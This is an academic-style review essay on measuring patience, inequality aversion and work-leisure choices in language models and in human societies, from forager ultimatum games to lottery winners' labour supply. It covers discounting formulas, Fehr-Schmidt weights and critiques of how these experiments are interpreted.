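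Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, in *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (2018), found that customers of an Italian bank became much more risk-averse after the 2008 financial crisis, and argued that changes in their wealth did not explain it. They suspected that fear was the cause. In a laboratory experiment, students who had watched a scene from a horror film accepted lower sure sums instead of a gamble than students who had not. The result fits Hanson's claim that poverty changes behaviour by frightening people, although watching the film had not made the students poorer.

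## Measuring patience

To measure patience, researchers ask people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Someone who values $100 now and $110 in a month equally has a monthly discount factor of 100/110, or about 0.909. A single choice shows only that the factor is above or below some level, so researchers vary the amounts until the person's choice changes. To compare answers about different delays, they need a rule for how value falls with time.

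### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Under exponential discounting, each month of waiting shrinks the value by the same factor. If δ (delta) is the monthly discount factor, a sum x that arrives after d months is worth

V = x · δ^d.

Under hyperbolic discounting, it is worth

V = x / (1 + k·d),

where k sets how steeply value falls. Indifference between $100 now and $110 in a month gives k = 0.1 a month. The two rules then agree about the first month and diverge afterwards.

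| Delay in months | $100 is worth now, exponential (δ = 0.909) | $100 is worth now, hyperbolic (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $91 | $91 |
| 6 | $56 | $63 |
| 12 | $32 | $45 |
| 24 | $10 | $29 |
| 60 | $0.33 | $14 |

A yearly factor worked out from a one-month question, 0.32 or 0.45 here, therefore depends heavily on the rule the researcher assumed.

The rules also differ on whether people stick to their plans. Offered $100 now or $108 in a month, this hyperbolic chooser takes the $100, because $108 in a month is worth only $98 to them now. Offered the same sums in 12 and 13 months, they prefer the $108, which is worth $47 now compared with $45 for the $100, but a year later they will switch to the $100. An exponential chooser with a factor of 0.909 takes the earlier sum both times. People often reverse themselves in this way. *Why wait?* (2026) lists regularities that neither formula captures,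 such as steeper discounting of small rewards than of large ones, so the same person can have a higher k for $20 than for $1,000.

Some economists keep the constant factor δ but also multiply every delayed reward by a second factor, β (beta), which measures present bias. A β of 1 means that immediate rewards get no extra weight.

### The first tests

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number up to three years after that. They used tokens instead of money so that the same question would work in 22 languages. Both options were delayed, which excluded present bias. The later amount included interest at yearly rates from 5% to 200%. Because the models sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences, Goli and Singh inserted a prewritten reply in which the model agreed to take part.

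GPT-3.5's chance of waiting depended only on the length of the delay, not the size of the reward. It was no more likely to wait three extra years for 27,000 tokens than for 1,157, so no discount factor can describe its choices. GPT-4 responded to the amounts but was much less patient than people, whose yearly discount rates in earlier studies were all below 100%. It became more patient when it had to explain its reasoning first, though still less so than people. Both models also waited more often in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future without a special tense. Studies of human speakers had reported the same pattern.

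Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, added a competence check. They had nine models choose between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years, and asked each question 100 times. A model passed if it always preferred some money to none and never valued a later $1,000 above an earlier one. Without the check, a preference for $0 now would have counted as extreme impatience. Six of the nine models failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two versions of Llama 2 sometimes chose $0 now over money later, while the smallest Llama 2 and Mistral 7B valued the $1,000 more after some longer delays than after shorter ones.

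GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed the check, and all three discounted the future more steeply than people did in a 1991 experiment. The hyperbolic formula fitted the two GPT-4 models' answers almost perfectly but accounted for only 57% of the variation in Gemini's, so k describes Gemini's answers less accurately. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass such a check and still misunderstand the task.

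### Later models look more patient

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), each model chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. They excluded models whose answers gave no consistent discount curve. GPT-4o's curve was close to a hyperbola and far from an exponential, and the hyperbolic formula fitted better for larger models. The researchers concluded that larger models give considerable weight to the future.

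The shape of the curve can't support that conclusion alone. A hyperbola falls more slowly at long delays than an exponential that starts equally steeply, but with a large k it still describes an impatient chooser. The shape could also come from using simple interest. Someone who demands 10% of the original sum for each month of delay has the discount curve 1 / (1 + 0.1d), where d is the delay in months, and this curve is a hyperbola. A model that failed to compound interest would therefore produce the same curve as one that shared the human preference for immediate rewards.

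*Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found that the models clustered at the patient end of the range. Four of them, o3-mini, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, had discount factors above 1, so they valued a later dollar more than a present one. Gemini's median β was 1.13, which indicates the opposite of present bias. These results suggest the models were not weighing the sums consistently, so their high ranking is weak evidence of patience.

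*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies where a small model represents time preference internally, but it also includes more recent estimates from several models. The models took a 27-question test that psychologists use with people. Claude and Gemini both had a discount rate, k, of 0.0016 a day, compared with 0.013 for ordinary human participants. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $95 today to the two models and about $72 to the people.

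The low figures partly reflect the fixed questions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also raised the later sum in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the point at which the model switched to waiting. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had a k of 0.0025 on the standard test but a median k of 0.018 in this search, which indicates less patience than the human average. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, they found a switching point for only 10 of the 27 questions. In one answer it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing a need for immediate access to the money.

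Larger models also had trouble. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 of them a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. With no deadline in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 mostly chose the later sum whichever option was listed first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it almost every time when it was listed second, but only about 20% of the time when it was listed first. Their average across the two orders, about 60%, mostly reflects a tendency to pick the second option rather than moderate patience. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a more basic failure in most of the models it covers, including several that reason before answering. Their chance of choosing to wait did not change in an orderly way with the delay and the extra money on offer.

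### Choosing when to take a job

All these tasks resemble textbook questions. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) instead inferred patience from a job search, using John McCall's 1970 economic model. Each day, an unemployed worker receives one job offer. The worker can accept it and earn that wage every day for life, or refuse it, collect a benefit for the day and see a new offer tomorrow. The researchers gave the language model the benefit, the average and spread of wages, and a daily chance of dying, and told it to maximise its lifetime income.

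A patient worker holds out for a better wage. Let b be the benefit, w* the lowest wage the worker will accept, and w a future offer. Leaving aside the chance of dying, w* satisfies

w* − b = [δ / (1 − δ)] × E[max(w − w*, 0)].

The left side is what the worker loses today by refusing w*. On the right side, E[max(w − w*, 0)] is the average daily improvement from tomorrow's offer, counting offers below w* as no improvement. The factor δ / (1 − δ) is the present value of receiving one dollar every day from tomorrow on. Suppose the benefit is $50 and each offer is equally likely to be $100 or $200. A worker whose lowest acceptable wage is $100 gives up $50 today by refusing it, for an average improvement of $50 a day, so δ is 0.5. If the lowest acceptable wage is $150, δ is 0.8, and if it is $190, δ is 0.97.

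Cook and colleagues tested eight open models, all small enough to run on modest hardware, on many combinations of benefits, wages and risks. For each combination, they looked for a wage at which the model switched from refusing to accepting, allowing for occasional inconsistent answers, and then for a discount factor that would explain it. The average factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. For the same model and wording, the factor typically varied by 0.2 to 0.3 from one combination to another.

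These discount factors are too low to reflect a preference for early money. Each period is a day, so at a factor of 0.8, $100 in a month would be worth 12 cents now. The models were also told to maximise lifetime income, and a model that followed this instruction would discount later wages only for the chance of dying, whatever its preferences. The estimates therefore mostly measure how far the models fell short of solving the problem. Cook and colleagues had expected impatience because post-training rewards assistants for quick, satisfying answers, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

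*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates giving later consequences too little weight from failing to consider them at all. A single discount factor does not distinguish these two errors. For example, a worker who thinks only one day ahead will take a poor job no matter how much they care about the future.

The job search was also harder to fit to economic theory than the paper's simpler games about sharing money, where the standard formula for fairness can account for almost any split. In the job search, dozens of separate answers have to imply a single lowest acceptable wage, and that wage has to be at least as high as the benefit, since no degree of impatience explains taking a permanent job that pays less than unemployment. Gemma 3, the largest of the eight models, had a clear lowest acceptable wage in 1,080 trials, and some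 discount factor could explain 874 of them. For Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, the figures were 618 and 273. Mistral 7B accepted nearly every offer, and no discount factor fitted its behaviour. Both versions of Phi 4 with extra training in reasoning did worse than the ordinary one.

Many models immediately recognised McCall's job-search problem, so Cook and colleagues also presented it as the sale of a good or a financial asset. Mistral Small 3.1's estimated discount factor was 0.46 higher in the job version than in the asset version, while Phi 4's was 0.38 lower. Varying the persona's age, occupation and background made almost no difference, which matters for studies of poverty that rely on describing a poor worker.

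### Interest rates, advice and recall

A patient answer does not necessarily show that a model values the future. The model may be comparing the offer with a market interest rate. If a bank lends at 5% a year, someone offered $100 now or $115 in a year should wait even if they want the money today, because they can borrow $100 now, repay $105 out of the $115 and keep $10. Or the model may be giving advice it considers prudent, which is usually to wait.

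The market explanation doesn't fit the 27-question results well. A k of 0.0016 a day amounts to simple interest of about 58% a year, so Claude and Gemini required a far higher return than any bank pays. One result from Rios-Sialer and colleagues fits the advice explanation better. They told Qwen3-8B to answer as a person dependent on heroin. People with this dependence discount the future about twice as steeply as others. When the model reasoned before answering, it chose the later sum in 22 of 27 questions and wrote about recovery and self-control. In one question it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 at once, which no positive interest rate can justify.

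*EconEvals* (2025) has models choose between money now and more money later on a user's behalf, and calculates the interest rate their choices imply. As a control, a companion task states the rate to use, which tests whether the model can do the arithmetic. If a model passes this task but its choices imply a different rate when none is given, it is relying on something besides calculation. Because the choice is for a user, however, the result may reflect how the model gives advice more than its own preference. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 treated gambles differently when it played a character than when it advised one, but they did not repeat the comparison for patience.

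Two changes to the question would better distinguish the explanations. If the stated bank rate were 25% instead of 5%, a model that follows interest rates should take the $100, since it could grow to $125. If the rate stayed at 5% but the question added that the chooser has no food, that model should still wait for the $115, because borrowing to eat and waiting leaves more money than taking the $100. A cautious adviser, however, would probably tell a hungry person to take the cash and avoid debt.

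The model may also recognise the experiment. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model was asked how it had chosen its answers. The model identified a standard test of discounting, cited the economist David Laibson and described working out where a typical person would switch. Models can invent such explanations afterwards, but this one shows that the model had enough information to imitate human impatience.

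### Wealth, farming and patience in people

Patience tends to rise with personal income and, across 116 countries, with national income, according to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a research network's summary of work by Becker, Borner and colleagues. Their paper, *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (2026), combined international surveys. Richer individuals also take more risks, but people in richer countries often take fewer. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that preferences varied more within countries than between them.

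In the surveys, richer people are more patient, which is the opposite of what Hanson's theory seems to imply. This does not refute the theory, because patient people save and study more and may be richer for that reason. Farming history does seem to affect patience. Becker and colleagues link present-day patience to crop yields before industrialisation. *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (2016), by Oded Galor and Ömer Özak, proposes that where investment in crops brought good returns, farmers learned that waiting was worthwhile and passed the habit on. In that account, patience comes from good returns to farming rather than from the poverty and fear that Hanson emphasises.

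The poor may also choose earlier money without being less patient. In *Scarcity and Intertemporal Choice* (2023), Eesha Sharma, Stephanie Tully and Xiang Wang argue that people who are short of money choose whichever payment meets the need they are worried about. They take the money now if the need is immediate, but may wait if it lies in the future. *Why wait?* makes the related point that hazards give people good reason to take an earlier reward, because they may never collect the later one.

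Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang found evidence for this distinction in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (2016). They surveyed low-income Americans, some just before payday and others just after. The group surveyed before payday was more inclined to take money early, but no more inclined to put off a tedious task. A shortage of cash explains why only the choice about money changed, since general impatience should have affected both.

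### When a poor character takes the money

This effect can be large enough to hide any real difference in patience. Suppose a person has $50 to live on this month and $1,000 next month, can't borrow, and spends everything in the month it arrives. They are perfectly patient, meaning they value both months equally, and their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what they spend. An extra $100 now triples this month's spending. An equally valuable payment next month would have to triple that month's spending too, which takes $2,000. A researcher who recorded only the two payments would calculate a monthly discount factor of 0.05. If the same person had $50 in both months, they would prefer $110 next month to $100 now.

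A model that takes early money when a prompt describes it as poor may be reasoning sensibly about its circumstances, with no change in its preferences. Researchers can check by changing when the money is needed. If the rent is due today, choosing $100 now is consistent with both need and impatience. If the rent is due in a month and there is plenty of food at home, the need is a reason to wait, so taking the money early is better evidence of impatience. Researchers can also avoid using money by offering a choice between a dull task today and a longer one next week. However, a language model doesn't get tired, so its answer would probably describe what a person in that position would do.

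A poor character's choice to wait is just as ambiguous. It would fit Hanson's farmer values, but the model may instead be turning a character in difficulty into an example of self-control, as Qwen3-8B did with its recovering addict. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could make waiting plainly foolish by offering the same sum on both dates, or a later payment from someone who has already failed to pay.

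## Measuring fairness in dictator and ultimatum games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money, say $10, and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and neither player gets anything if they do. A purely selfish player gives nothing in the dictator game but may still offer a large share in the ultimatum game, because a refusal would leave them with nothing. The dictator game therefore measures generosity, and the extra amount that people offer in the ultimatum game measures their fear of rejection.

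Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, summarise the usual results among university students. In the ultimatum game, students most often offer half and on average offer 40 to 45%, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time. In the dictator game, they most often give nothing, and the average gift is 20 to 30%. By this comparison, students offer roughly two-fifths of a typical ultimatum offer to avoid refusal.

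### Envy and guilt

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt expressed inequality aversion as a formula with two weights:

U = own − a × max(other − own, 0) − b × max(own − other, 0),

where "own" and "other" are the two players' payoffs. The envy weight, a, is the cost of each dollar by which the other player is ahead. The guilt weight, b, is the cost of each dollar by which the chooser is ahead.

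Suppose a dictator gives away x dollars out of $10, up to half. The dictator keeps 10 − x and is ahead by 10 − 2x, so

U = 10 − x − b(10 − 2x) = 10(1 − b) + (2b − 1)x.

Each dollar given away costs the giver a dollar but narrows the gap by two, so giving is worthwhile up to $5 if b is above 0.5 and never worthwhile if b is below 0.5. Nobody gives more than $5, because that would cost money and add envy. The formula therefore predicts gifts of nothing or half, and it can explain a gift of $2 only as a random deviation.

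A responder who accepts an offer of x dollars, where x is less than 5, gets x − a(10 − 2x), and one who refuses gets zero. The responder therefore refuses any offer below

10a / (1 + 2a).

With an a of 1, the threshold is $3.33. It approaches $5 as envy grows but never reaches it. For a pot of $10,000, all these amounts are a thousand times as large, because the formula predicts the same percentages for a pot of any size.

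*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found average human weights of 0.467 for envy and 0.331 for guilt. A responder with average envy refuses offers below $2.41, and a dictator with average guilt gives nothing. The average gift is still above zero because guilt varies from person to person. Fehr and Schmidt originally assumed that 40% of people have a guilt weight of 0.6. If those people split the money equally and everyone else keeps it all, the average gift is 20% of the money.

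### The Federal Reserve's allocation games

Cook and colleagues, who estimated patience from a job search, also had ten open models play the dictator game. In their version, the second player can refuse the offer, but the first player then keeps the whole pot, so refusing does not penalize the first player. To check that the models understood such games, they also ran a "pie game", in which the first player divides the pot and the second chooses which portion to take. Even a selfish first player should divide the pot equally, and the models mostly did.

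Most models also offered close to half in the dictator game, whatever the size of the pot. Gemma 3 always gave nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually gave little. Several models' offers varied with their role. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44% when it played "Player A" against "Player B", 16% when it divided the pot with the user, and 1% when it advised Player A. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45% in the first two roles and 1% as an adviser. But the adviser's prompt stated that Player A wanted as many points as possible, so the low offers may reflect that instruction rather than the role.

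Cook and colleagues estimated the Fehr-Schmidt weights for nine models, leaving out Gemma 3 because its answers never varied. Maverick had a guilt weight of about 0.17. The other eight models' guilt weights ranged from 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2, several times the human average. Taken literally, a guilt weight above 1 means that a model would discard some of its own money to reduce its lead over the other player.

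However, dictator choices can't show how large these weights are. The estimate has three unknowns (the two weights and the amount of random variation in the answers), but the answers provide only two pieces of information, which are how quickly offers become rarer below half and how quickly they become rarer above half. For Phi 4, the published weights are 1.48 for guilt and 1.82 for envy, but weights of 0.99 and 0.66 with half as much random variation predict exactly the same answers. The data do support the conclusion that the guilt weight is above 0.5 for all of these models except Maverick.

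The researchers then tried three ways of changing the offers, starting with disguising the game. In one version, a currency trader decides what discount to offer a large buyer, and if the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price. The arithmetic is the same as in the dictator game, but both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. The models' written reasoning suggests the disguise worked partly because it stopped them from drawing on research about such games. It also removed most reasons to be generous, since few people would think a trader owes a bank a discount.

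Disguising the game in other ways had mixed effects. When a traveller wanted to sell leftover yen, Phi 4 still recommended a discount of about 50% for both an acquaintance and a best friend. Gemma 3, which gave nothing in the plain game, suggested reducing the rent by 12 to 13% when the game involved a landlord and a tenant.

The second method was to assign the models personas. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans, each with an age, a job, a home town and a short description. The choice of persona explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but at most 6% in any other model's. The other models tended to keep their usual split and justify it in character. For example, as an accountant called Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% and attributed this to her professional values.

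For the third method, the researchers gave each model pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent". They recorded the difference in the model's internal activity and added a multiple of it while the model played. Pushing toward self-interest moved offers toward zero, and pushing toward fairness moved them toward half. Even Gemma 3 shared equally under an extreme push. The researchers had derived the difference from the currency-trading version, so its effect on the plain game suggests that the models represent the two situations in related ways, but it doesn't show that the same internal feature produces their ordinary equal splits.

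### System prompts, amounts and units

Cook and colleagues tested only open models. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues tested eight models from eight companies, concentrating on details that should not matter. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game and ran each ten times. They then varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing text a developer places before the conversation).

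Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. When the models split it unequally, they mostly gave away more than half. Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception, keeping the larger share more often than the others did. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 stayed closest to an equal split across the different amounts and units.

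Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, except to Mixtral. Longer prompts taken from commercial chatbots had larger effects. Grok's prompt made Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama more generous, and DeepSeek's prompt did the same for those three models and DeepSeek V3. Claude's prompt changed little. Researchers who call a model directly may therefore measure a different level of generosity than chatbot users encounter.

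Gemini's answers were among the least stable. It gave away a larger share as the amount grew, while people tend to give a smaller one. It was also far more generous when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin" for the currency. No theory of fairness predicts that difference, so it is a framing effect.

### When the other player can refuse

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play both sides of the ultimatum game with pots from $10 to $10,000. Sometimes a model played for itself and sometimes it advised a person, and the opponent was either a person or another AI. The table gives averages over all these conditions.

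| Model | Average share offered | Smallest share accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Offers varied widely between conditions, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.3's average offer of 44% looks similar to human offers, but with $10 at stake it offered about 90% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person. As the pot grew, four of the models offered a smaller share, Gemma 3 offered a larger one, and GPT-5 mini's share hardly changed. The Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot account for these effects of pot size.

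Many of the models' explanations for offering more than half were about avoiding a refusal, so these offers may not show generosity. Mistral, for example, recommended keeping $1 and giving $9 to an AI opponent so as not to end up with nothing. In another version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that these offers reflect the risk of rejection. If so, the models greatly overestimated that risk, since Llama 3.3 would itself have accepted about 10%.

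GPT-5 mini made the opposite mistake when advising one person on an offer to another, suggesting only about 3 or 4% of a $10 pot. This follows the textbook solution for two selfish players, but people reject offers of 20% about half the time, so a user who took the advice would usually get nothing.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested whether subtracting a model's dictator gift from its ultimatum offer isolates its fear of rejection. They gave ten models both games in nearly identical words. Five, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game. Fear of rejection can't be negative, so the subtraction does not measure it for these models.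 DeepSeek-R1 came closest to textbook selfishness. It almost always gave nothing as a dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, although it often offered more after considering the smallest amount the other player might accept.

Newer chatbots may be less extreme than the models in the table. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu repeated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. Each offered an average of between 30% and 47%.

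### Politeness, memory and delegated decisions

Even if these measurements are accurate, they may not show that models have a taste for equality. Post-training rewards answers that people find considerate, and an equal split looks the most considerate. The games are also among the most famous in economics, so a model may be repeating what it has read. *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view, attributing models' choices in the ultimatum game to regularities in how they respond to prompts rather than to real motives.

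There is good evidence that memory plays a part. Phi 4 justified a dictator offer of 40% by stating that people commonly accept 40 to 50%. That finding comes from the ultimatum game and is irrelevant where a refusal costs the chooser nothing. Gemma 3, which gave nothing, made the same mistake when it reasoned that the other player would accept a tiny amount. But models that simply repeated human dictator game results would give about 28%, so the equal splits must come from somewhere else, perhaps the ultimatum results or the general idea that half is fair.

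Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the models' explanations that copying played little or no role. The explanations are weak evidence for this, because a model can repeat a familiar answer and then supply a reason for it. Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn against taking the explanations at face value.

The evidence for politeness is also mixed. Models that share to please the user should be most generous when the user receives the money, but Mistral Small 3.1 offered the user far less than the fictional Player B, and Mistral Small 3.2 and both reasoning versions of Phi 4 also gave the user less. A more general habit of sounding fair would fit the results better. None of these experiments compared a model before and after post-training, as Ouyang and colleagues did for risk, so nobody has shown how much of the habit comes from post-training.

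A company that lets a model negotiate with suppliers will lose money if the model gives away 90% of the gains, whether it does so from kindness, politeness or memory. People may also hold a model acting on someone's behalf to a stricter standard than a person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate possible ways to divide £10. They rated splits as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did. In a second experiment, people found it more acceptable to refuse a machine's offer than a human's.

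This reply holds only where the delegated task resembles the game. A model that splits a "pot" equally may give a currency buyer nothing, and an instruction to maximise points can stop it from splitting equally at all. A company that wants to predict how a model will negotiate should test it on negotiations. The reply also doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether poverty changes a model's inequality aversion, since a memorised answer of half could stay the same however poor the prompt says the chooser is.

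### Foragers, farmers and markets

People also interpret these games through what they already know. Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. In nearly all of them, the stakes were at least a day's local wages. The table shows eight of the groups.

| Group | Livelihood | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whale hunting and trade | 57% | 4 of 20 test offers invented by the researcher |
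| Aché, Paraguay | Gardening and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Shona, Zimbabwe | Farming | 44% | 9 of 118 |
| Sangu farmers, Tanzania | Farming | 41% | 5 of 20 |
| Mapuche, Chile | Small-scale farming | 34% | 2 of 31 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | Slash-and-burn gardening | 26% | 1 of 21 |

Offers varied much more across these societies than among students in different countries. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, a shorter report on the project by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, ranked the societies by how much people relied on markets and how much they gained from working together. Together, the two rankings accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers. The Lamalera, for example, hunt whales in canoes with crews of a dozen or more and have to divide the catch, while the Machiguenga seldom work with anyone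 outside the family.

These results fit poorly with a simple contrast between egalitarian foragers and hierarchical farmers. The Hadza, who still live mainly by hunting and gathering, offered less than the Shona or the Sangu farmers, but the lowest offers in the table came from the Machiguenga, who grow crops and have no rulers above the family. Ranalli's suggestion that trade changes values fits the link with markets better than Morris's emphasis on energy does. This isn't a clean test of Morris's view, because he wrote about people's acceptance of rank and wealth differences across whole societies, and an offer to an anonymous neighbour is a narrower measure.

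Henrich and colleagues also found no significant relation between people's offers and their wealth relative to others in their group. This does not support the idea that wealth makes people share more, although wealth may vary too little within a small village to reveal an effect.

The Hadza are the hardest group to reconcile with Hanson's expectation that foragers share and dislike inequality. As dictators, they gave 20% on average and most often 10%. As responders, they rejected 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, they appear to have considerable envy and little guilt. Henrich and colleagues connect this to daily life, where Hadza hunters share meat widely, but many look for chances to avoid sharing and do it because they fear gossip and exclusion. On this account, the Hadza are egalitarian because they enforce equality on one another.

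The Aché do not fit this account. They also share meat, but none of them refused an offer, and 94% offered more than 40%. A returning Aché hunter often leaves his kill at the edge of camp and says he caught nothing, so that others can find it and divide it. Henrich and colleagues think that some players treated the money like such a catch. Similarly, when Orma players took part in a related game about contributing to a common fund, they named it after their village collections for schools and roads. A language model has no village life to compare these games to, so the closest match may well be an economics paper.

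### Anonymous money and shared food

According to Cognition and Culture's *Do economic games tell us something about real behaviours?*, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner ran dictator and ultimatum games among the Ju/'hoan people of the Kalahari and then followed what the players did with their winnings. The players were stingy in the games and did not punish low offers, although they were generous and did punish in daily life. Wiessner attributed the difference to the games' anonymity, which removed the customs and emotions that govern sharing.

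Similarly, the Hadza share food everywhere, but *What explains Hadza food sharing?* reports that they gave less in both games than people in complex societies do, and less in small camps than in large ones. An essay in Evonomics suggests that in small-scale societies generally, cash games with strangers measure market norms, so a player who keeps the money may be favouring family and friends over someone unknown.

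The games may not show which members of a community are more generous. In *Collective Action in Action*, Gurven and Winking compared the game choices of Tsimane villagers in Bolivia with how much they shared food, visited one another, worked together and contributed to a feast. None of these behaviors was reliably related to how much the villagers gave in the games. The games may still reflect a community's customs on average.

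Giving away food also differs from giving away money. A hunter with more meat than his family can eat before it spoils loses little by sharing it, and may receive meat from a neighbour after his next failed hunt. A dictator who gives away $5 loses the full $5 and has no further contact with the recipient. Einwiller and colleagues replaced dollars with kilograms of rice in one test, but nobody in the prompt was hungry, and the players would not have to meet again.

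## Measuring the choice between work and leisure

Researchers have studied the choice between work and leisure less than risk, patience or fairness. A model can answer a question about $10 as though the money were its own, but an hour off means nothing to it because it has no working day, doesn't get tired and owes no rent. Researchers therefore have to specify whose leisure they are asking about.

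Studies measure the choice between work and leisure in three ways. Some ask a model to choose as a human worker would. Others give it a labour-supply problem, in which it calculates how many hours a worker should work. This tests competence rather than preference, because the problem has a correct answer. A third group lets the model choose or decline tasks it would do itself, and records which ones it avoids.

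### How unearned income should change hours

Economic theory suggests a direct test: change a worker's unearned income and see how many hours they choose. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour, has 16 waking hours a day, and gets satisfaction

U = ln(consumption) + ln(leisure).

If the worker works h hours and receives y dollars a day from other sources, consumption is 20h + y and leisure is 16 − h. A little more work adds satisfaction at the rate 20 / (20h + y) through consumption and removes it at the rate 1 / (16 − h) through lost leisure. At the best choice of h the two rates are equal, so 20(16 − h) = 20h + y, and

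h = 8 − y / 40.

For any wage w, the formula is h = 8 − y / (2w).

| Other income per day | Hours at $20 an hour | Hours at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 8 | 8 |
| $160 | 4 | 6 |
| $320 | 0 | 4 |

Economists call the fall in hours down each column the income effect. A higher wage also makes the worker richer, but it raises the pay they give up for each hour off, and for a worker with no other income these two effects cancel exactly. A researcher who makes a character rich by doubling their wage may therefore find no change in hours, or even an increase. To isolate the income effect, the researcher has to keep the wage fixed and vary unearned income.

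Real people respond much less than this formula predicts. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish lottery winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize. Someone who won $100,000 and spread it over 20 years would have an extra $5,000 a year. The formula predicts that they would earn $2,500 less a year, but the Swedish figure implies a drop of about $1,100.

### Hours worked by foragers, farmers and people in rich countries

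In Hanson's theory, foragers work less than farmers, and people return to shorter hours as they grow rich. The best-known evidence about foragers comes from the anthropologist Richard Lee, who followed a Ju/'hoan camp for four weeks in 1964. He estimated that adults spent 12 to 19 hours a week getting food. Marshall Sahlins used these figures to call foragers "the original affluent society", because they wanted little and could get it with little work.

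The main dispute is over what counts as work. When Lee later included making tools and housework, the total rose to about 42 hours a week. A 40-hour office week also leaves out cooking and cleaning, so comparing it with Lee's first figure is misleading. In *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000), David Kaplan also questioned whether such a short period was typical and whether people who were often hungry should count as affluent. Other foragers work longer. For example, Kim Hill and colleagues (1985) found that Aché men spent nearly seven hours a day getting and processing food.

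Broader comparisons still suggest that farming brought more work. Ross Sackett's 1996 dissertation combined time-use studies from many societies and estimated that foragers and small-scale gardeners worked about 6.5 hours a day on average, while intensive farmers and industrial workers worked about 8.8. Mark Dyble and colleagues (2019) compared Agta people in the Philippines who mainly forage with others who have taken up farming. The farmers worked about 30 hours a week outside camp and the foragers about 20. This comparison is especially useful because the two groups share a culture, although the people who took up farming may have differed in other ways.

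The longest working hours may have come with early industry. Hans-Joachim Voth used court witnesses' testimony to reconstruct working time in England between 1750 and 1830, and found that the working year lengthened considerably as people stopped taking Mondays and religious holidays off. This supports Khan's objection that long hours at dull tasks were more typical of early industry than of farming. According to Michael Huberman and Chris Minns (2007), full-time workers in many Western countries worked 60 hours a week or more in 1870 and about 40 by 2000. Alexander Bick and colleagues (2018) found that adults in poor countries today work about 50% more hours than adults in rich ones.

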